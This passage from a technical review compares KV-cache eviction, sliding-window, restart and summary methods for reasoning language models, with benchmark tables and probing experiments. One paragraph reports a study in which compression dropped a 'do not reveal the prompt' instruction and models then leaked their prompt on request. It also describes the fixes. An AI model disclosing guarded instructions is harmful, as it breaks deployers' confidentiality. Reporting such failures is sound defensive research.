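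Wang and colleagues compared this with SnapKV, R-KV, VaSE and TriAttention on three sizes of Qwen3 and on Phi-4-reasoning. The six tests were MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Cache budgets were about a quarter of the length of a typical trace, or a third on LiveCodeBench. The table gives some of the results as percentages, with the two years of AIME combined.

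| Model and test | Full cache | Random Attention | TriAttention | VaSE | R-KV | SnapKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 93.9 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 56.2 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 46.1 | 48.2 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 64.2 | 61.0 | 59.2 | 59.6 | 49.4 | 41.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, MATH-500 | 92.2 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 85.3 | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 95.1 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 85.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
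| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 95.0 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 85.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, LiveCodeBench | 88.6 | 80.6 | 83.4 | 79.7 | 77.9 | 60.9 |

Random Attention matched its closest competitor, TriAttention, on average across all 20 combinations of model and test, with results ranging from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 points ahead. Of the 80 comparisons with the four scored methods, only four significantly favoured the scored method. Random Attention also produced 32% to 43% more tokens per second than TriAttention when serving many requests, because it doesn't have to compute scores.

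Compression still reduced accuracy. Random Attention scored below the full cache in all 20 combinations, by about 4 points on average. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B's error rate rose from 6.1% to 12.6%.

Accuracy alone understates the damage, because the traces also became longer. Qwen3-4B averaged 5,300 tokens on MATH-500 with the full cache, 7,100 under Random Attention, and 14,200 under SnapKV. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) reports a similar effect for R-KV with a quarter of the cache. Two models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces wrote 39% and 79% more on MATH-500, with longer outputs on as many as 399 of the 500 problems.

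### Losing the question

TriAttention always keeps the prompt. SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE always keep only its first few tokens, and keep the others only if they score well. Comparisons with TriAttention therefore reflect both how good the scores are and whether the question is still in the cache. Wang and colleagues separated these two effects by making every method keep the whole prompt. The table shows accuracy before and after this change. The recency window keeps only the newest tokens.

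| Method | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | Phi-4-reasoning, MATH-500 | Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 70.3% → 82.9% | 36.9% → 49.2% | 84.4% → 88.9% | 44.2% → 66.7% |
| R-KV | 81.0% → 81.2% | 48.2% → 47.1% | 90.9% → 90.2% | 63.6% → 65.5% |
| VaSE | 80.9% → 81.2% | 46.1% → 47.0% | 85.3% → 89.5% | 56.2% → 66.4% |
| Recency window | 24.6% → 84.3% | 9.3% → 51.9% | 66.5% → 88.4% | 32.3% → 65.8% |
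| Random eviction | 45.9% → 87.4% | 23.1% → 53.0% | 75.9% → 91.0% | 43.4% → 67.8% |

The change helped most where a method had been dropping more of the prompt. According to Wang and colleagues' logs, an attention head kept only 11% to 22% of the prompt under SnapKV, compared with 26% to 67% under R-KV. SnapKV gained 4.5 to 22.5 points, while R-KV never gained more than 2.

When the prompt was protected from eviction, the recency window's accuracy on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B rose from 24.6% to 84.3%, higher than SnapKV, R-KV or VaSE reached with the same protection. Part of that recovery may come from keeping the attention sinks, since the unprotected window seems to have dropped the first few tokens along with the rest of the prompt. But SnapKV already kept those tokens and still gained a lot from the protection, so the question itself must matter.

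Many earlier comparisons are hard to interpret for this reason. In Liu and colleagues' tests, for example, StreamingLLM scored only 6% on GSM8K with a cache of 128 entries. At that size, it discards the question almost as soon as the model starts working, so the score is very weak evidence that models need their old reasoning. Wang and colleagues blame the same problem for other researchers' poor results with random eviction.

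Losing the prompt doesn't explain every difference, and choosing what to keep by score can evidently work worse than choosing at random. With the prompt protected, SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE scored within about 2 points of Random Attention on Phi-4-reasoning, but they were still 4 to 6 points behind on Qwen3-4B. On AIME, R-KV trailed by 11 points.

One possible reason is that selecting tokens by score can keep favouring the same ones, leaving less room for the rest. Under Random Attention, a head held 19% of the trace tokens that were 1,000 to 2,000 tokens old, compared with 11% under R-KV and 9% under VaSE. R-KV's results also depend on how it weights attention against redundancy. Wang and colleagues weighted the two equally, and found that R-KV's recommended attention weight of 0.1 scored 7 to 9 points lower on Qwen3-4B.

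Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, found much the same for questions about documents, where the prompt makes up most of the text. The prompts were about 1,920 tokens long, and the cache held 256 entries. Garcia scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer. Without protection, all seven eviction methods scored below 0.04 with Qwen2.5-3B, and the model tended to repeat fragments of text until it reached the length limit.

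Garcia then reserved 26 places in the cache for each end of the prompt, where the instructions and the question are. Random eviction's score rose from 0.027 to 0.250. The methods based on attention did slightly better, rising to 0.290, close to the full cache's 0.315. The model could lose most of the document and still give fairly good answers if it kept the instructions and the question. Protecting the ends helped far less on much longer documents of 64,000 tokens.

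An eviction method can also lose one part of a prompt and keep another. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) compressed prompts that contained a task and an instruction not to reveal the prompt. When the secrecy instruction came first, several methods evicted more of it than of the task. The models still did the task well but revealed the prompt when a user asked. When the task came first, the models did worse on it instead.

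Chen and colleagues reduced the leaks by forcing each method to keep the key phrase of the secrecy instruction, or to evict the same share of each part. Their models weren't writing long traces, but the problem could easily arise there too, and an instruction that appears only once can be evicted without affecting scores on a maths test.

### How long does a token survive?

The trace has no such protection under Random Attention, which cuts it again every 64 tokens. With a budget of $K=1{,}024$ and a buffer of $r=64$, each round keeps 1,024 of the 1,088 entries outside the buffer. If we ignore the space that the prompt takes up, a token survives $n$ rounds in a given head with probability

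$$p_n=\left(\frac{K}{K+r}\right)^n=\left(\frac{1{,}024}{1{,}088}\right)^n\approx 0.94^n$$

Half of the tokens are gone after about 11 rounds, or roughly 730 tokens of writing. After 57 rounds, only 3% remain.

Suppose the model writes 126 in an early step and again later. The table treats 126 as a single token and gives the chance that a copy remains in one layer of Qwen3-4B.

| Rounds since the model wrote 126 | A given head has a copy | At least one of eight heads has a copy |
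|---|---|---|
| 57 | 3% | 23% |
| 19 | 32% | 95% |
| 57, 38 and 19 | 40% | 98% |

Most of the benefit of restating 126 comes from the newest copy, which has been through the fewest rounds. So a model that keeps writing down the values it is using will usually have a recent copy of each, even though Random Attention does not measure which values are important.

Random Attention also favours recent text, though it doesn't measure the age of tokens or the attention they receive, because older tokens have been through more random draws. This makes it similar to the recency window with the prompt protected. It scored 1 to 3 points higher than that window in all four settings of the prompt test, so keeping a thin sample of older text seems to help a little.

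### Do copies in several heads help?

The model may be unable to use a value if only one key-value head keeps a copy of it. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted an invented fact, such as "Let zq = 4729", into real MATH-500 traces and asked Qwen3-4B for the value 15 evictions later. They fed in the text token by token so that the model could not restate the fact. They also chose which of the eight key-value heads kept the fact and removed it from the others.

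| Heads that kept the fact | Correct value |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| The best single head | 3% |
| The best head and the next best | 60% |
| Three heads | 83% |
| All eight | 99% |

The second of those two heads managed only 1% alone, so together they did far better than the sum of their separate results. The jump looks so large partly because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. Wang and colleagues also used a graded measure, based on the log-probability $\ell$ of the correct value:

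$$R=\frac{\ell_{\text{tested}}-\ell_{\text{deleted}}}{\ell_{\text{kept}}-\ell_{\text{deleted}}}$$

Here "kept" means that every head has the fact and "deleted" means that none does. The log-probability averaged −0.19 when the fact was kept and −13.59 when it was deleted, so an average of −6.89 would give an $R$ of 0.5. In a related test, the answer depended on two facts in different heads. One fact alone gave an $R$ of 0.10, the other gave 0.16, and both together gave 0.31, which is only slightly more than their sum of 0.26.

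The model can also retrieve a fact when no attention head keeps a readable copy of it. Wang and colleagues split a fact's tokens among the heads so that no head kept two neighbouring tokens. The model still gave the right value 33% of the time, compared with 39% when the same amount of the fact was kept as an intact sentence.

On ordinary maths problems, though, keeping different tokens in different heads hardly matters. When Wang and colleagues made every head keep the same random positions, Qwen3-4B scored 87.1% on MATH-500 with 1,024 cache entries and 78.8% with 512, compared with 87.4% and 78.9% when each head drew its own. TriAttention's heads also tend to keep the same positions, and it is about as accurate as Random Attention.

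The text itself is therefore the likely reason models tolerate random eviction. Wang and colleagues think models restate the values they are still using as they write a trace, but they infer this from the accuracy results and from the repetition that R-KV's creators found. They didn't count how often values reappear. A model may also have moved on to a later result, such as 504, and no longer need 126. Or it may recompute a missing value, which would help explain the longer traces.

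### Cutting recent text

Random eviction did much worse in another study. In *AbridgeKV*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided traces into blocks of 512 tokens and cut each block to 128 cache entries once the model had finished it. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 60 competition problems, where it scored 29.8% with the full cache. Keeping random entries lowered the score by 11.7 points, and 53% of runs reached the 32,000-token limit. Keeping the newest entries lowered it by 7.1 points, and keeping those with the most total attention lowered it by 19.8.

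This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who also kept about a quarter of the text, but the two methods cut different parts. *AbridgeKV* removed three quarters of each block as soon as the model finished it. With the budget of 4,096 that Wang and colleagues used for competition problems, a head still holds about 78% of the text from 1,000 tokens ago. Models apparently need much fuller access to recent text than to old text.

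R-KV's result in the same study fits this explanation. With a fixed budget of 4,096 entries, which leaves recent text mostly intact, it lost only 1.2 points on a larger set of 446 problems. But its traces were 40% longer, and 32% of runs reached the limit. The authors think models recompute results they have lost.

### Facts that appear only once

If the model never restates a fact, the cache has no later copy to fall back on when the original is evicted. Wang and colleagues tested this by announcing a passcode once, letting each method evict cache entries as usual for 57 rounds, and then asking for the passcode.

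| Method | Correct passcode |
|---|---|
| R-KV | 84% |
| VaSE | 34% |
| TriAttention | 2% |
| SnapKV | Under 1% |
| Random Attention | 0% |

By then, under Random Attention, a given head has only a 3% chance of holding any particular token of the passcode. R-KV probably does so well because it penalizes keys that resemble others, and a passcode is unlike anything else in a maths solution.

This is an advantage of scoring, but it doesn't predict accuracy on the benchmarks. R-KV is usually less accurate than Random Attention, while TriAttention does as well as any other method even though it almost always loses the passcode. Facts that appear once and matter much later are presumably rare in these traces, although nobody has counted them.

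A puzzle called pointer chasing shows how badly random eviction can do when nothing is repeated. It has $n$ entries, each pointing to another. If entry 1 points to 7, 7 points to 3, and 3 points to 9, then three steps from entry 1 lead to 9. In *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need?*, Xiao Wang (2026) analysed an algorithm that follows $k$ steps in $T=\lceil\log_2 k\rceil$ stages by repeatedly doubling the length of its jumps. At each stage, it needs one particular entry in the cache.

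If the cache holds $s$ entries chosen without looking at the pointers, the chance that every stage succeeds is at most

$$\left(\frac{s}{n-T}\right)^T+\frac{2T^3}{n}$$

With 10,000 entries, half of them in the cache, and eight steps to follow, $T$ is 3 and the limit is about 13%. If the cache can be updated at each stage using the information found there, the chance of success is $s/n$, or 50%. This chance doesn't depend on the length of the chain, because only the first entry has to be in the cache by luck.

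Xiao Wang argues that this result helps explain why methods based on attention beat random ones in practice, but much of that gap arose because the random methods lost the prompt. The proof also covers a model that answers in a single pass, while a reasoning model can write down each step and so create a fresh copy of its current position. If the list of pointers is in the prompt and fits in the cache, Random Attention keeps all of it. The result is more relevant to facts that a model writes only once in its trace.

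Xiao Wang also proves a limit that applies however well a method chooses entries. A model with $L$ layers and $s$ cache entries can follow $k$ steps in one pass only if

$$L\ge\left\lceil\frac{k-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

This restriction is weak in practice, since with 36 layers and 1,024 entries it allows more than 36,000 steps. A stricter limit, which also counts how much information each layer can carry, has been conjectured but not proved, and it would be about the same for models of ordinary width.

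### Code and long sessions

Programs are likely to contain facts that appear only once, because code often defines a name and uses it much later. Coding prompts also tend to be longer. On LiveCodeBench they average 557 tokens, about six times as many as on MATH-500, so a method that drops the prompt loses a lot of information. When Wang and colleagues protected the prompt, SnapKV's score with Phi-4-reasoning rose from 31.4% to 66.6%, and VaSE's rose from 37.3% to 64.6%.

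Protecting the longest prompts, though, uses half of the 3,072-entry budget before the model has written anything. Much of their text describes input formats and similar details, so a better rule might keep only part of it.

TriAttention has the same overhead, yet it beat Random Attention by 2 to 3 points on LiveCodeBench with the two larger Qwen3 models. Qwen3-32B also wrote 18,400 tokens per problem under Random Attention, compared with 12,800 under TriAttention and 10,300 with the full cache. Wang and colleagues suggest that random eviction loses names and interfaces that the model defined only once, but they haven't tested this.

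*PACE* (Chatterjee, 2026) tests this difficulty with coding sessions. Early steps define class names, constants and a rule for calculating fees. Many thousands of tokens of unrelated code follow before the model has to write programs that use the definitions. With Qwen3-8B, sessions of 100,000 tokens and a budget of 2,048 entries, H2O passed 42% of the checks. In a separate set of sessions, SnapKV passed 3%. SnapKV keeps the entries that the current step attends to, and it chooses them before the steps that need the definitions.

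Chatterjee's method uses a plan that lists which definitions each later step will need, and it keeps those definitions in the cache. On its own, this raised the score to only 63%. The model often had the right names and values but applied them incorrectly.

Distance seems to be the reason. In another experiment, the cache always held over 99% of the necessary tokens, but the score was 93% when the definitions were 2,000 tokens back and only 64% when they were 90,000 tokens back. Chatterjee then renumbered the tokens left in the cache so that the model treated them as at most 8,192 positions away. In the main test, this raised the score from 63% to 97%. There were only five sessions at each distance, but the effect of renumbering is large and appeared in several experiments.

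The model passed 96% to 100% of checks when the definitions were within 8,000 positions, but only 69% to 77% when they were more than 16,000 positions away. A token can therefore be in the cache and still be hard to use. Reasoning traces can be longer than 16,000 positions. If they behave in the same way, restating a value helps even when the original copy is still in the cache, because the new copy is closer.

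In one of Chatterjee's coding tests, a language model drew up the plan but failed to note that the final program depended on the fee rule. The method still passed 92% of checks, probably because the plan included an earlier answer that restated the rule.

### Why removing one copy can be harmless

Suppose that the value 126 appears three times in the cache. A researcher who removes one copy at a time will conclude that the model needs none of them, even if it needs at least one to answer correctly.

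The planted-fact test shows the same for heads. Three of the eight heads were enough for 83% of answers, but the model never answered correctly when all eight had lost the fact.

Experiments that remove one token or cache entry at a time, such as Yu and colleagues' tests for AvoKV-E, can therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its trace. Random eviction can too, since it seldom removes every copy of a recent value. A stronger test would remove every copy of a value and then check whether the model can still use it.

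In the *AbridgeKV* experiments, Cai and colleagues trained a model to replace each finished block with a smaller set of stored vectors. They then removed the vectors for the block where a number first appeared, or swapped them for another block's. When the next block reused that number, the probability of its later digits fell from 0.99 to about 0.69. The model was clearly using that block's vectors, but it could often predict the digits without them, whether by recomputing the number or from clues in the remaining text.

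## Can a model continue from recent text or a summary?

Random eviction leaves a thin sample of old text in the cache. Stricter experiments remove all of the old text, so the model has to continue from the prompt and its latest few thousand tokens, or from short summaries of what it wrote before. Reasoning models do this surprisingly well on maths problems. It is less clear whether they have lost the deleted information, because the remaining cache entries may still hold some of it.

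### Keeping the prompt and the latest text

Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, plotted where Qwen3-1.7B attends during one AIME 2025 trace, averaged over all layers and heads. Much of the attention goes to the first four tokens, which act as attention sinks. The rest of the prompt and the marker that opens the reasoning also get more than the middle of the trace. Attention falls through the trace and then rises steeply near the end, most of all at the newest token. This average would hide a few heads that keep attending to particular old sentences, as receiver heads do, so it only weakly justifies deleting the middle.

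Their method, Prefix Sliding, keeps the whole prompt and a window of the newest tokens, and evicts everything in between. With a 100-token prompt and a window of 4,096 tokens, the cache never holds more than 4,196 entries, however long the trace gets. Wang and colleagues tested the same rule, a recency window with a protected prompt. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B without retraining. Each score averages 64 runs, and the token columns give the average output length.

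| Window | AIME 2025 | Tokens | GPQA | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 27.7% | 47,643 | 35.9% | 30,107 | 89.8% | 9,310 |
| 4,096 | 33.9% | 29,943 | 37.0% | 16,707 | 91.5% | 7,069 |
| 8,192 | 35.8% | 19,373 | 38.0% | 13,605 | 91.4% | 6,229 |
| 16,384 | 35.3% | 19,872 | 38.2% | 14,378 | 91.5% | 6,160 |
| Full attention | 34.2% | 19,158 | 37.6% | 11,403 | 91.7% | 6,056 |

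With a window of 4,096 tokens, accuracy is within a point of full attention on all three tests, but the model writes 56% more on AIME and 47% more on GPQA. It still finishes sooner because, in traces of 32,000 tokens, it writes 3.7 times as many tokens per second as with full attention. Muennighoff and colleagues say the advantage comes from writing more text in the same thinking time, not from better individual tokens.

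Comparing accuracy at equal time makes sense for someone paying for computation, but comparing it at equal length reveals more about rereading. The 8,192-token window comes closest to an equal-length comparison. Its AIME traces are 1% longer than with full attention, and its accuracy is 1.6 points higher, which could be chance. But that window covers 42% of an average AIME trace and all of a typical MATH-500 trace, so the model loses access to much less text than it would with a smaller window. In a short reinforcement learning run with a 7-billion-parameter model and the same window, accuracy was also comparable to full attention at equal length.

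As with other eviction methods, a smaller cache leads to longer traces. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, the traces are 2.5 times as long, but accuracy on AIME still drops by 6.5 points.

On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the same model needed a longer window, of at least 16,384 tokens, to match full attention. Muennighoff and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that the model would start writing a function, then reason in the code's comments, sometimes for thousands of tokens. By the time it returned to the code, the beginning of the function might have left the window.

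Some models have a built-in window that limits many of their layers to recent text. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, which Kontonis and colleagues describe, 24 of the 32 layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. The model scores 67.9% on AIME 2026, about the same as Qwen3-8B at 66.8%. But the other eight layers attend to all the text, so this doesn't show that a model can work without its older text.

### Restarting from 256 tokens

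A sliding window moves forward one token at a time, whereas a restart removes most of the text at once. When the model reaches a limit, the software deletes everything except the prompt and a short carry-over, and the model continues from there. The carry-over can be the last part of the trace, word for word, or a summary. Commercial models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 use summaries this way, which developers call compaction.

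Muennighoff and colleagues compared four methods on AIME 2025, with 4,096 tokens of working space and up to 262,144 tokens of output:

- Prefix Sliding
- a plain sliding window, which doesn't protect the prompt
- restarts from the last 256 tokens
- restarts from a summary of at most 256 tokens, written by the model itself

Prefix Sliding gave the best accuracy for a given thinking time. The plain window stopped improving early because it loses the question. Both kinds of restart could reach good accuracy but took longer, partly because the model has to process the carried text a second time. The extra processing counts against them in this comparison even when they lose no information.

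The choice of 256 tokens also puts restarts at a disadvantage. Muennighoff and colleagues picked it in a trial with a single restart and 2,048 tokens of space. Each carried token left room for one less new token, so carrying 64 tokens allowed about 4,000 tokens of reasoning in all, and carrying 1,024 allowed about 3,000. AIME traces from this model average 19,000 tokens, so almost every run failed, with accuracy between 2% and 4% at every setting. Such a trial can hardly show how much text a model needs to continue a long solution, and they acknowledge that the best value probably depends on the working space and the number of restarts.

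On one AIME problem, the model repeated work it had already done, whether it restarted from recent text or from a summary. The problem concerns a trapezoid with an inscribed circle and asks for the sum of the squares of its parallel sides, which is 504. After a restart from the last 256 tokens, the text began in the middle of a formula and soon reached 504, but the model then went through the whole derivation again before answering. The summary gave it both lengths, $12+6\sqrt3$ and $12-6\sqrt3$, so it only had to square them and add, but it still started the problem from scratch.

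That summary contained all the essential information. A model can be given the right information and still not build on it, perhaps because a question followed only by a summary is an unusual input. Changing the wording around the summary helped a little. Adding a worked example of how to write and use a summary raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 23.2% to 26.4%.

### Restarting from 4,000 tokens

Restarts work much better when the model keeps more text. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure called Delethink in *The Markovian Thinker*. A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its present state. In Delethink, the state is the question and a fixed amount of recent text.

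In the standard setting, the model first writes 8,000 tokens as usual. The software then clears the cache and builds a new prompt from the question, the first 100 tokens of the trace (in case they contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens. The model processes this text afresh and writes 4,000 more, and the cycle repeats. If $C$ is the size of a chunk, $m$ is the number of tokens carried over and $I$ is the maximum number of chunks, the longest possible trace is

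$$C+(I-1)(C-m)$$

With $C=8{,}000$, $m=4{,}000$ and $I=5$, this comes to 24,000 tokens.

Delethink is a useful experiment because the model processes the carried text afresh. Under eviction or Prefix Sliding, the model computed the surviving cache entries while older text was still readable. Under Delethink, it computes the new entries from only the question and the carried text, so the deleted text can affect later steps only through the words that remain.

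In the conference version of the paper, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) applied this to models not trained for it. The table covers three sizes of R1-trained Qwen. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary reasoning with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and the second is for restarts.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 28.2% → 37.6% | 24.2% → 29.7% | 33.7% → 34.6% | 18.8% → 19.9% |
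| R1-Qwen-7B | 53.1% → 64.8% | 39.3% → 47.5% | 49.5% → 50.1% | 38.2% → 40.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 68.9% → 72.6% | 52.9% → 52.5% | 59.1% → 57.5% | – |

Aghajohari and colleagues elsewhere attribute the smallest model's 9-point gain on AIME 2024 to reasoning for up to 128,000 tokens, so the gain doesn't show that forgetting helps, even though the caption describes the budgets as identical. Without restarts, these models rarely use more than about 40,000 tokens. After a restart, the model has access to only a few thousand tokens of its own work, and they suggest that it therefore behaves as if it had plenty of room left and is slower to stop.

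Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They took a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to reason for up to 24,000 tokens, and ran it with restarts. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, its accuracy rose by nearly 4 points as it continued past its usual limit. Chunks of 16,000 tokens, which kept more of its earlier text in context, helped less.

With equal token limits, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was about as accurate with restarts as without them. This is the more important result for rereading because, at a limit of 24,000 tokens, the model can write up to 16,000 tokens after its first restart without access to most of its earlier reasoning and still be about as accurate.

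Other models need to carry over more text. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can handle texts of 256,000 tokens, matched its normal accuracy with chunks of 16,000 tokens when half of each chunk was carried over, but was less accurate with chunks of 8,000. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B also did better with the larger chunks, nearly matching its normal accuracy. A bigger or better model evidently doesn't need less of its recent text, perhaps because its steps are longer or because it follows more lines of reasoning at once.

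Two methods with equal scores can also solve different questions. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved about the same number of questions with and without restarts, but it solved 18 only with restarts and another 18 only without them. Aghajohari and colleagues counted a question as solved if most of the answers to it were right, so some of these questions were probably borderline.

Crosswords are a harder test because the model has to keep track of every word it has found. Restarts made almost no difference to Qwen3-30B-A3B on 7 by 7 puzzles, but on 14 by 14 puzzles the share of correct words fell from 24% to 20%. Maths solutions usually narrow down to a few results, so recent text can contain most of what the model needs. In a large crossword, the number of words to track keeps growing, and the model loses some of them unless it copies out the grid again.

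### Training a model to restart

A model can learn to write text that is easier to continue from. Aghajohari and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning under Delethink, with chunks of 8,000 tokens and traces of up to 24,000. They rewarded only correct final answers, so training favored text near the end of a chunk that helped the model finish the problem in a later one. The model became at least as accurate as one trained the same way with access to its whole trace. A third model, limited to 8,000 tokens in total, was 5.5 points less accurate, so the text after the first chunk improved accuracy.

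With chunks of 4,000 tokens, the trained model was only slightly worse. With chunks of 2,000, carrying 1,000 tokens forward, it started far lower and stayed behind, though it still improved on the original model. Another 150 training steps with traces of up to 96,000 tokens brought accuracy on AIME 2024 to 49%. The solutions averaged 36,000 tokens, but the model never saw more than 8,000 tokens at a time.

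Aghajohari and colleagues offer two guesses about why this works so well. Language models do most of their early training on short texts, so they may reason better when they have less to read. Also, people who write out their reasoning tend to carry the necessary results forward, and models that learned from such writing may do the same. The second guess agrees with Wang and colleagues' explanation of why random eviction works.

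### Replacing blocks with summaries

Summaries can keep results from much further back than a window of recent text can. In MEMENTO, the method of Kontonis and colleagues, the model divides its trace into blocks and writes a summary, called a memento, after each one. It then continues from the prompt and all the mementos so far, without the summarized blocks.

To teach this, Kontonis and colleagues rewrote 228,000 traces from QwQ-32B. A language model scored each gap between sentences as a place to divide the trace, and an optimization procedure chose the divisions, favouring high scores and blocks of similar size. Blocks average about 1,150 tokens and mementos 194. The mementos for a typical trace total about 1,850 tokens, compared with 10,900 for the blocks.

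The mementos had to keep everything that a later step might need, including definitions, formulas, intermediate values, the chosen strategy and approaches that had failed. The model that wrote them was not allowed to derive anything new or correct mistakes. A second call to a language model then marked each memento out of 10:

| What the memento should contain | Points |
|---|---|
| Key formulas, copied exactly | 3 |
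| Important numbers | 2 |
| The names of the methods used | 2 |
| The results of any checks | 1 |
| Only confirmed findings | 1 |
| Findings before process | 1 |

Only 28% of first attempts scored 8 or more, but 92% did after feedback and revision. One early memento, for a problem about a basketball series, described the general approach but left out the recurrence the calculation relied on. It scored 5, and the revised version with the recurrence scored 8. These scores reflect what the designers expected a model to need. The designers didn't test which items mattered by leaving them out.

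In one trace, the trained Qwen3-32B works on a problem about all arithmetic sequences of integers that start at 4 and contain both 24 and 34. The first block works through the definition at length, with remarks such as "Hmm, let's break this down step by step". Its memento keeps the formula for the terms, the two conditions and the possible common differences, 1, 2, 5 and 10. From these the model can get the four tenth terms and their sum, 178, without going back to the block.

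The models were trained first with full attention, to learn the format, and then with the blocks hidden. The table shows their accuracy. The middle column shows the accuracy of the same models after training on the original, undivided traces, which separates the effect of the extra training from the effect of losing the blocks.

| Model and test | Original model | Trained on full traces | MEMENTO |
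|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2026 | 75.2% | 74.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, eleven competitions | 62.7% | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2026 | 71.7% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2026 | 66.8% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, eleven competitions | 54.3% | 49.2% | 45.1% |

Qwen3-32B lost 2.6 points on AIME 2026, 1.1 of them from the extra training alone. The other 1.5 could be chance. Across all eleven competitions, the drop of 2.3 points from the middle column is too large to be chance, but small for a model that lost about five sixths of its old text. Qwen3-8B lost more points, which suggests that the larger model writes better mementos or uses them better.

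Reinforcement learning brought Qwen3-8B back to 64.9% on AIME 2026. This matches the version trained on full traces, but that version had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison favors MEMENTO. The training rewarded only correct answers, and the model began to write fewer and longer blocks, which Kontonis and colleagues had to cap at 7,000 tokens. A longer block lets the model read its own reasoning for longer before losing it, so that access seems to have helped it reach correct answers.

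### Does deleted text survive in the cache?

The model can still read a block while it writes the memento, so the entries it stores for the memento may contain information that is missing from its text.

Kontonis and colleagues tested whether this matters by removing the leftover information. If $T_i$ is a block and $M_i$ its memento, the normal method keeps the cache entries that the model computed for $M_i$ while it could read the prompt, the earlier mementos and $T_i$. In the test, the model wrote $M_i$ in the same way, but the software then cleared the cache and had the model process the prompt and the mementos $M_1,\dots,M_i$ again, without any blocks. This changed only the stored vectors and left the words of the memento the same.

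Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The lower figure comes from only eight runs per problem, compared with 64 for the higher one, but its standard deviation is about 3 points at most, so the 15-point drop is clearly real.

They also looked for leftover information directly. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of real AIME 2025 traces and ran the model over the text with MEMENTO's usual masking. Then they trained a small network to predict each digit from a memento's stored vectors. None of the test passcodes appeared in the network's training examples. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

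| Memento | Could it read the block with the passcode? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before that block | No, the passcode didn't exist yet | 10% | 10% |
| Directly after it | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| One block later | No, the block had gone | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The text of the mementos had nothing to do with the passcode, so the digits must have come from the stored vectors. The memento before the passcode served as a control, showing that the network wasn't picking up a flaw in how the examples were built. The result for the later memento shows that information can pass from one set of vectors to the next after the original text is gone. Most of this information was in the upper layers. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy for the later memento was 10.8% in the fourth layer, barely above chance, and 26.5% in the last layer.

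At 26.7% accuracy per digit, the network recovers little of the passcode. If errors on the five digits were independent, it would get the whole passcode right about once in 740 attempts. A trained network may also find information that the model itself never uses. In Wang and colleagues' planted-fact test, once every head had lost the number, the model could not recall it from neighbouring entries.

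In a small four-layer model that Kontonis and colleagues trained for comparison, the leftover signal weakened with distance but was still detectable seven blocks later. Its strength stayed about the same during training while the model's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so some information evidently leaks forward whether or not the model has learned to use it.

### Why did recomputing the vectors do so much harm?

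The 15-point drop has at least two possible causes. The recomputed vectors may lack information that the model needs, and they may also be unfamiliar to it. During training, every memento that Qwen3-8B read had vectors computed with the block in view. In the test, the vectors for the same words were computed from a sequence of terse notes with no reasoning between them. A typical trace has about nine blocks, so any harm could build up over several rounds.

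Kontonis and colleagues attribute the drop to lost information, but they used the same trained model in both conditions, so their test can't separate lost information from the model's unfamiliarity with recomputed vectors. A better test would train a second copy of the model on the same mementos with recomputed vectors throughout. If that copy recovered most of the 15 points, unfamiliarity would be the main cause. Until someone runs this test, the 15 points are best read as an upper limit on how much the leftover information helped this model.

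Delethink also recomputes every vector, but it hardly hurts models that weren't trained for it, probably because of the text it carries forward. Four thousand consecutive tokens of reasoning look much like what the model normally reads and include the working behind recent results, so the model can rebuild vectors close to the ones it had. A 194-token memento gives it far less to rebuild them from once the original block is gone.

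Training for Prefix Sliding provides another estimate of how much stored vectors depend on deleted text. Muennighoff and colleagues had the model write up to 16,384 tokens with a window of 2,048. They recomputed the probabilities of the last 2,048 tokens using different amounts of the trace and measured the KL divergence from the original probabilities. The divergence was above 0.1 when they supplied only those 2,048 tokens and much lower with 4,096. It was slightly lower still with 8,192, and supplying the whole trace made no clear further difference.

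With 4,096 tokens, each of the last 2,048 can read its entire window directly. Longer stretches can improve predictions further only through what the vectors inherited from older text, and the improvement was small. By this measure, inherited information hardly affects the average prediction. A few important predictions could still depend on it, since they would barely change an average over thousands of mostly easy tokens.

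### The words and the state

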